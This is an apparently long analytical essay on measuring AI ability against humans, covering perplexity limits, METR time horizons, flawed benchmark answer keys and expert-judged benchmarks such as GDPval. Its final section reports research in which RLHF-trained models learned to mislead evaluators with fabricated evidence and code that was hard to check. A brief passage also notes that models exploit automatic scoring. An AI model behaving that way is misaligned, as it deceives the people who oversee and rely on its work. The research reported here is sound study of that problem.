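This old result is relevant to a proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made on 30 November 2026. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise these limits over time. Before passing a limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggest perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

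Perplexity has the advantage of needing no human judges or expert-written answer key. Models can also keep improving on it long after they have passed people, whereas most benchmarks stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right.

But human perplexity is a poor baseline for such a limit. If small models had already beaten it by 2022, knowing that an AI stays within some margin of it is little help in judging whether the AI exceeds people at research, persuasion or hacking. The laboratories would have to choose a perplexity figure and then find out separately which abilities come with it.

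Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks well.

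Go illustrates Kaplan's first objection. The same KataGo network can play like a weak professional without search and at a superhuman level with it, yet the network alone predicts moves equally well in both cases. Language models can similarly do much better when they have more time to reason or can use tools, with no change in how well they predict ordinary text.

A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could still make its models better at tasks by using methods that don't lower perplexity, such as reinforcement learning. The limit would then slow down development that lowers perplexity and favour these other methods. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, especially early in training, when models learn by predicting text.

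### How much room is there above people?

A limit on how far AI may exceed people matters only for tasks where AI can exceed them by a lot. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that relatively few real-world tasks are like this. They accept that computers far outperform people at chess, but they think that in many other areas irreducible error is high and trained people are already close to the minimum possible error. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

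Success in games may be a poor guide to forecasting ability. A chess position has a definite value, which a stronger player can always estimate more closely. But an election may depend on a scandal that nobody could have known about when making the forecast, and no amount of intelligence removes that uncertainty.

Diagnosis is more like chess in this respect, because the patient already has the disease and the right test will often reveal it. An accuracy of 83% shows that it was possible to do much better than the generalists, who scored 36%, though perhaps not so much better than a team of specialists. In text prediction, people were not close to the lowest possible error either.

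In forecasting, the evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The Metaculus bots improved rapidly and then drew level with the professionals, as they would if both were near the lowest achievable error. But bots that were going to overtake the professionals would also draw level first, and two seasons of results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The best argument against Narayanan and Kapoor starts from the fact that nobody has measured the irreducible error. That error depends on what a forecaster knows and can work out, so what looks like chance to one may be predictable to another. Suppose a person gives each of ten events a 50% chance and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A better-informed forecaster recognises that five of the events have a 90% chance and the other five a 10% chance, and expects a score of 0.09. The person's own results would not show that a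 lower score was possible. If five of the ten events happen, the 50% forecasts even look perfectly calibrated.

Experts have misjudged the gap between current and best possible performance before. The best awari programs, for example, turned out to be much further from perfect play than people had expected. Computer models came to predict the weather far better than forecasters had without computers. Those earlier forecasters might reasonably have thought they were near the limit of what anyone could predict, because weather is chaotic.

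An AI forecaster can also read far more than a person and reconsider thousands of questions every day. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that more reading adds little if the deciding facts don't exist yet. That is probably right for some questions, such as who will win a close election in two years, and less so when the relevant information is public but scattered.

Prediction markets might provide more direct evidence, because their prices combine the views of many people with money at stake. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a trader can also profit by reacting to news faster than others.

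Even if the story is true, the system need not have been much better than people on any one question. Under the betting strategy that makes money grow fastest in the long run, each bet multiplies the trader's money by the probability the trader gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability implied by the market price. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000. This would take about 1,100 successive bets with an average advantage of 1 point per question on the Metaculus scale, or about 220 with 5 points, ignoring fees and limits on bet size. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that there is little room to beat people on each question, and a system could still gain an enormous advantage by using that room thousands of times.

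Researchers could average human and AI forecasts to test whether people are near the floor, even without knowing where the floor is. Suppose the true probability of an event is 60%, people say 50% and a model says 70%. Each is off by 10 points, but their average is right. If people were already at the floor, averaging in the model's forecasts could not improve their expected score. An average that reliably beat the people alone would therefore show that they had room to improve, even if the model was no better than they were.

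A direct comparison needs more questions than Metaculus now uses. The margin of error for one season is about 6 points, so a single season would probably miss a real 3-point advantage for the bots. Detecting that advantage even half the time would take more than four times as many questions.

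## Human performance as the unit of measurement

A Brier score or a perplexity figure means little to most readers without a human score on the same test. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, uses human performance as the unit itself. Its time horizon measures a model's ability by how many hours skilled humans need to do the tasks the model can complete.

### The case for comparing AI with people

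A comparison with people is easy to interpret. If a model completes half of the software tasks that take a professional two hours, a manager with no technical training has a rough idea of what it can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Because the index isn't tied to any outside quantity, it can include more kinds of test, but its points are harder to interpret.

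Comparisons with humans also help show which jobs AI can automate. An employer choosing between a model and the current staff needs to know how often each makes mistakes, so the model's score against an answer key isn't enough.

Finally, human performance can provide a scale for difficulty where the subject matter has none. A program either works or doesn't, but there is no natural unit for how hard it was to write. Lines of code are a poor measure, since a programmer can spend a day finding a one-line fix. Measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale. Researchers can also use it to compare models as far apart in capability as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, which they can't do with individual benchmarks.

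### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has five steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
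2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the length is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, or 40 minutes.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. The researchers fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
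5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the length of the task and h is the agent's time horizon, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever β is.

Suppose a model gets these results:

| Time skilled people take | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
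|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the eight-hour tasks, t/h is 4, so the predicted chance of success is 1/5. On this curve, the model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Real results are scattered around the curve, but the fourfold gap between the horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

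A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

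### Horizons in November 2026

In the original study, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

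METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number taking people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success curve never falls to 50% within the range that people have timed, so the horizon is an extrapolation.

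Longer tasks also take more human hours to measure. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts in the whole original study. Some of the new attempts would fail and provide no completion time.

Other important work can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that METR added to cover it. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. Models were also improving on the tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure doesn't cover those tasks.

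### The unit is human, but the check is mostly automatic

Human completion times determine the scale of a time horizon. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every model's horizon would double without any model solving more tasks. But people usually don't judge whether the model succeeded. Code that fails its tests, for example, counts as a failure even if experts would prefer it to a colleague's.

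The separation isn't complete, because some tasks have a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, and the researchers have to decide what counts as success. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so success means doing as well as a typical person did in a working day.

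An automatic check, like any answer key, can also be wrong. METR looks for runs in which a model got credit by exploiting the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the result. The check can also be too narrow. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of using the automatic score.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from how often 26 AI systems solved it. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result shows that the same proportional increase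 in horizon can reflect different gains in ability.

### Who the baseliners were

The people METR times, whom it calls baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

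In METR's original time horizon study, human baseliners succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. The researchers left out the failed attempts when they calculated a task's length, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

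The remaining times are based on few human attempts, typically about four per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

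The doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. However, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best baseliners, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the others and distort the trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

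The choice of whom to time makes an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If a fix takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 200, a model that completes half of such fixes has a time horizon of 20 minutes based on maintainers' times and more than three hours based on contractors' times. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could finish in two hours.

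METR gives little weight to its figures for human success rates, because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using these figures anyway, on the grounds that the fixed 50% success target is unfair to AI on long tasks, which people often fail too. It proposes defining the horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds as often as people do.

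This measure compares models with people more directly, but it depends much more on how motivated those people are. If the baseliners gave up on 30-hour tasks because they were bored, a model could overtake them without being better at the work. A model that beat people at every length would have no finite horizon, so the measure can rise sharply even when the model has improved only modestly.

### From tasks to jobs

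Because time horizons are measured in human working time, a long one can seem like stronger evidence about automation than it is. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because the test tasks come from a few technical fields, need little background knowledge and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve other people and produce results that no program can score.

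Tests on real work support this caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Capabilities Index. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of scores on Epoch's index into horizons, and the companies' work is also messier than METR's tasks, so the ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The comparison shows that it is risky to convert a horizon directly into the number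 of working days a company can save.

### What other tests report about people

METR's human data has gaps, but many evaluators publish far less. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 benchmarks that test how well models understand images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. One of those stated a time limit, and one stated the screen resolution. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a person missed something because it was hard to understand or because it was too small to see.

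Some human baselines come from very few people. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its makers once wrote that this baseline beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed the claim out. The 1.8-point lead was never informative with so few participants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error for the average of nine people would be nearly 8 points either way.

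Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for reliable comparisons between people and AI. They proposed a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, has similar requirements. Under this standard, evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how the human test differed from the model's. Those without a human baseline should explain why.

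Poor human baselines had already led to misleading headlines before the current generation of models. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that language models had surpassed people on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two popular tests of language understanding, and found serious flaws in the comparison. In SQuAD, for example, the task is to mark the phrase in a passage that answers a question. The human score came from checking one person's answer against other people's, so someone who included an extra word could lose credit for a correct answer. A model that learned where annotators usually start and end their answers could beat this baseline without understanding the passage better than they did.

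### Buckner's and Firestone's objections

A carefully reported comparison can still be unfair. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people often judge machines against an idealised human. He calls this anthropofabulation, which combines a human standard for what counts as intelligence with an exaggerated view of how well humans meet it.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner applies the idea to common criticisms of neural networks. One is that a network needs thousands of examples to learn what a child learns from one. But a child who picks up a new toy sees it from many angles, which is more like seeing a long series of images than a single one. Another is that nobody can explain a network's decisions, but psychologists have found that people often invent explanations for their own decisions afterwards.

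The obvious remedy is a human baseline, which measures how people perform instead of assuming it. Buckner's argument is weaker when the question is whether a system is safe to use without checking its output, because that depends on the system's error rate, not on whether people make the same mistakes.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone makes a related objection about test conditions in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A system can have an ability (competence) and still fail a test of it (performance) because something about the test gets in the way. Firestone therefore recommends testing people and machines under comparable constraints, or adapting the task to each.

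In one of Firestone's examples, part of what looked like a deep difference between human and machine vision came from asking people and the machine different questions. The images looked like meaningless patterns to people, but a neural network confidently labeled them as familiar objects. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say that the picture showed nothing. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label the machine had chosen, people's accuracy was well above chance.

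Unequal conditions can also favour the machine. The doctors in the preprint on MAI-DxO could not search the internet, and the people in the next-token experiments had little practice, so both comparisons probably understated what people can do.

Which test conditions are fair depends on the purpose of the test. A psychologist who wants to know whether a network can recognise an object should remove every obstacle unrelated to recognition. A hospital should test the system and its doctors under the conditions in which they would work, including time pressure and internet access. METR's rule of giving both sides the same instructions and tools suits a comparison with freelancers, but is less suitable for a comparison with experienced staff, whose main advantage is what they already know about the project.

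### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks consist of questions that are hard for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

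The questions come in families of four close variants to test whether a model is consistent. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100% on the families. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged only 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

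As in KataGo's endgames, small error rates add up. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. In Firestone's terms, the best models had the competence to solve these problems, but their performance was unreliable. Someone who wants to automate a process with thousands of simple steps needs reliable performance.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that misperceives an image then reasons from the wrong description.

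These results are also a good test of Buckner's objection, because the questions were not a random sample of easy ones. Each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Reviewers then kept only those where a failure would look absurd. A test built from pictures that had fooled at least one of five people would make human vision look unreliable too. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, and people would probably also make some mistakes over 544 questions. But the selection doesn't explain the inconsistency, since the models could solve the same problems on other tries.

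The failures also show that human time can be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model. Counting mugs takes a person a few seconds. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the curve from the worked example predicts about one failure in 10,000 on a ten-second task, but the best models failed on 2% to 4% of these questions. METR's tasks are mostly software, so its curve was never meant to cover questions about photographs, and a time horizon measured on one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another.

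## Experts as judges and as the source of the answer key

Evaluators rely on experts to settle questions that no program or later event can, such as whether a translation reads well, whether a floor plan is good enough for a client, or which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They also rely on experts for many questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Experts make mistakes, and a model's score measures its agreement with them, whether they write the answer key or judge the finished work.

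### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose that an expert writes the key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 of them wrong. Three test-takers then answer the questions:

| Test-taker | Really right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect model | 100% | 90% |
| A second expert, also wrong on 10%, with independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| A model that has learned all the key-writer's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

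The second expert matches the key when both experts are right, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. When both are wrong, their answers also match, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. This happens on another 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the questions.

A benchmark would report 82% as the human baseline, although both experts are right 90% of the time. Now suppose that a model scores 88%. It could be much better than the experts or much worse:

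- If the model's errors are independent of the key's, its true accuracy a satisfies 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.88, so a is 97.5%.
- If the model has learned all 100 of the key-writer's mistakes, it matches only 780 of the 900 correct entries, so its true accuracy is 78%.

Scores above 90% are more suspicious. Only 900 of the key's 1,000 entries are correct, so a model that scores 95% must have matched at least 50 wrong ones. It could have learned these errors by training on the same expert's labels or on the test itself, much as a model that trains on KataGo's evaluations can learn KataGo's mistakes.

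### Telling better answers from better imitation

One way to find out is adjudication, in which new experts review the questions where the model and the key disagree, without knowing which answer is the model's. The two models that scored 88% each disagree with the key on 120 questions. If the adjudicators are always right, they will side with the better model on about 98 of its 120 disagreements and with the imitator on none.

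A model that copies the whole answer key never disagrees with it, so reviewing only the disagreements would leave its score at 100%. Adjudicators should also check a random sample of the questions where the model and the key agree.

Another option is to have three new experts answer every question and use their majority answer as the key. If each expert is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Against this new key, the perfect model's score rises from 90% to about 97%, while the copying model's falls from 100% to about 88%. The improvement is smaller if the experts learned the same mistake from the same textbook, because a majority vote keeps any error that most of them share.

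When a later outcome is available, it is better evidence than expert judgment. For example, a biopsy can show that a radiologist and a model both misread a scan. Some tasks, such as translation, have no comparable outcome to check against.

### Audits of answer keys

Published answer keys contain many errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better reply to a request, and the other three cover science and mathematics.

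Their method relies on how the strongest models answer. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, they match it less often. Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each question:

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve runs from c, for very weak models, to d, for very strong ones. The researchers fitted it once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 fitted better.

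They flagged 874 of 19,164 questions this way. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Those rates imply that about one question in 15 has a wrong or debatable key. In one question, the answer marked as better was that women in Japan "are expected to take the lead in business meetings".

The weakness of this audit is that GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong, by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a false belief, a correct key will look wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows that this can often happen, using cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models had chosen the same answer against the key. Among roughly 1,000 of these questions that an automated verifier checked, the key was right in 65.4% and wrong in 23.8%. Land and Bikel's method should do better than a simple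 majority because it also accounts for which models disagree, but specialists would still need to confirm its results.

The number of errors found also depends on how strict the adjudicator is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a collection of people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. One model confirmed 191 errors in the test set, at least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. Human adjudicators can also make mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an expert who, while correcting a well-known benchmark, accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one.

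Many benchmark errors arise because developers often copy questions from older tests, mistakes included, or have a program or model produce the answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found a key that had apparently used a patient's haemoglobin value in place of albumin, and another that counted one part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no answer, so a model that correctly declined to answer would have lost marks. Physicians agreed in all seven reviews that the flagged errors were real.

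Such errors can change which system comes out ahead. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of benchmarks that ask models to turn questions into database queries. Correcting the questions and answers changed the ranking of the methods. The paper also cites an audit that found incorrect code passing the automatic tests in SWE-Bench, a software benchmark.

Land and Bikel also found a model that resembles the imitator in the worked example. Skywork-Reward V2 is a reward model, which scores replies the way people would, and it ranks highly on one of the benchmarks they audited. It agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone can't show which.

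A few errors in an answer key matter most when scores are high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists six models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions written by experts. The scores range from 92.6% to 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions, so a few mistakes in the key could change the models' order. Land and Bikel did not try to check this key because that requires specialists in each subject.

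### Human parity in translation

When experts judge finished work, there is no answer key to correct, but the result depends on who judges and what they see. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores people give human and machine translations. By that definition, a small or careless test makes parity easier to reach, because it is less likely to detect a real difference.

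Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the claim by asking raters to choose between human and machine translations, sometimes of single sentences and sometimes of whole documents. The raters preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents. Some errors are invisible in a single sentence. For example, a system might translate a company's name in two ways, each of which looks fine until a reader sees both.

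Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also changed the raters and the source texts. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations. Some of the Chinese test texts had themselves been translated from English. When Toral and colleagues counted only texts originally written in Chinese, the evidence no longer supported parity between human and machine translation.

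The original claim was true of certain raters reading isolated sentences, but it failed when the re-evaluations used conditions closer to those in which people read the news, even though the translation system was no worse. Läubli and colleagues expected the problem to grow as systems improved, because the remaining errors are the hardest to spot.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies expert judgement to a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

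Experts graded the models on 220 of these tasks. Each grader read the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables, such as reports, spreadsheets or slides. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In later results, the top model reached roughly 74%. These figures compare models with professionals, and a win doesn't show that the work was correct. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layout and came first overall, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating accurately.

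A second experiment also shows how much appearance can matter. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to check its work and inspect the layout, which got rid of the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

Expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right verdict and the graders' errors were independent, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. But many comparisons probably have no single right verdict, since one expert may care more about style and another about detail.

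### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could do freelance work that a client would accept. They collected 240 completed projects, including product designs, animations and architectural plans, mostly from workers on the website Upwork. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's, which is labelled as the reference. The agent succeeds if a majority of the evaluators judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

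When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a new high of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. US export controls had interrupted that evaluation after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of this progress comes from a set-up in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50.

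Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the original verdicts, compared with 71% in GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore little evidence that evaluators can recognise a success, although Mazeika and colleagues did recheck the successes when they calculated cost savings.

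### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ

The gap between the two benchmarks doesn't come from testing newer models on one of them. GPT-5 was tested on both in 2025, and it succeeded on only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects while the best models on GDPval were approaching parity with professionals.

The kind of work probably explains much of it. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks, such as writing and searching the web, as common to many professions. The projects they gave agents more often involve 3D models, video and sound. Many of the agents' failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files, or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

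The projects also take longer, averaging about 29 hours of human work compared with seven for GDPval. But length alone is a weak explanation, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. For the same reason, METR's time horizon method doesn't work on this benchmark.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also apply different standards. A GDPval grader could reasonably prefer an attractive report with one wrong total to a professional's correct but badly laid-out report, though a client might reject the attractive one. In the Remote Labor Index, every professional deliverable had already met its brief, so the AI has to match finished, usable work. However, the index's evaluators know which version is the AI's, and this could make them harsher.

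A rubric, which gives marks for separate parts of a task, can produce yet another figure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and the two best averaged 65%. But no model in Hong's later test met the standard for employees. A model can earn most of the marks and still leave work that someone has to redo. Mazeika and colleagues had tried rubrics and dropped them because work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

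GDPval's 74% is a reasonable estimate of how often experts prefer a model's draft on well-specified office tasks, but the Remote Labor Index is a better guide to whether a client could hand over a whole project.

### Automated judges

Expert judges are expensive, so both teams also tried using AI as a judge. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 points less than experts agreed with one another. The Center for AI Safety's judge did much worse on new models. Its developers had adjusted it to match the human success rate of 3.3% on earlier ones, and then tested it on two models it had not seen:

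| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at using 3D software.

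### Training on human approval

Human judges can also approve wrong answers, and training a model on their approval may make this more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the original model to earn high rewards. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF improves the answers or only makes them more convincing.

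"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" tested human evaluators on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, another small model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

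Wen and colleagues trained the first model in two ways. One reward model had learned from judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two replies. These are the results:

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
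| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

After training, the first model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. Incorrect programs often passed all of these tests.

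The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later answers, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The size of the effect may not generalise, because both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the time limits were short. In the programming task, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests for the problem rather than from people. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators also tended to use simple tests, and the rule agreed with their verdicts almost as well as they agreed with one another. But a developer with better tests would give the model less to exploit.

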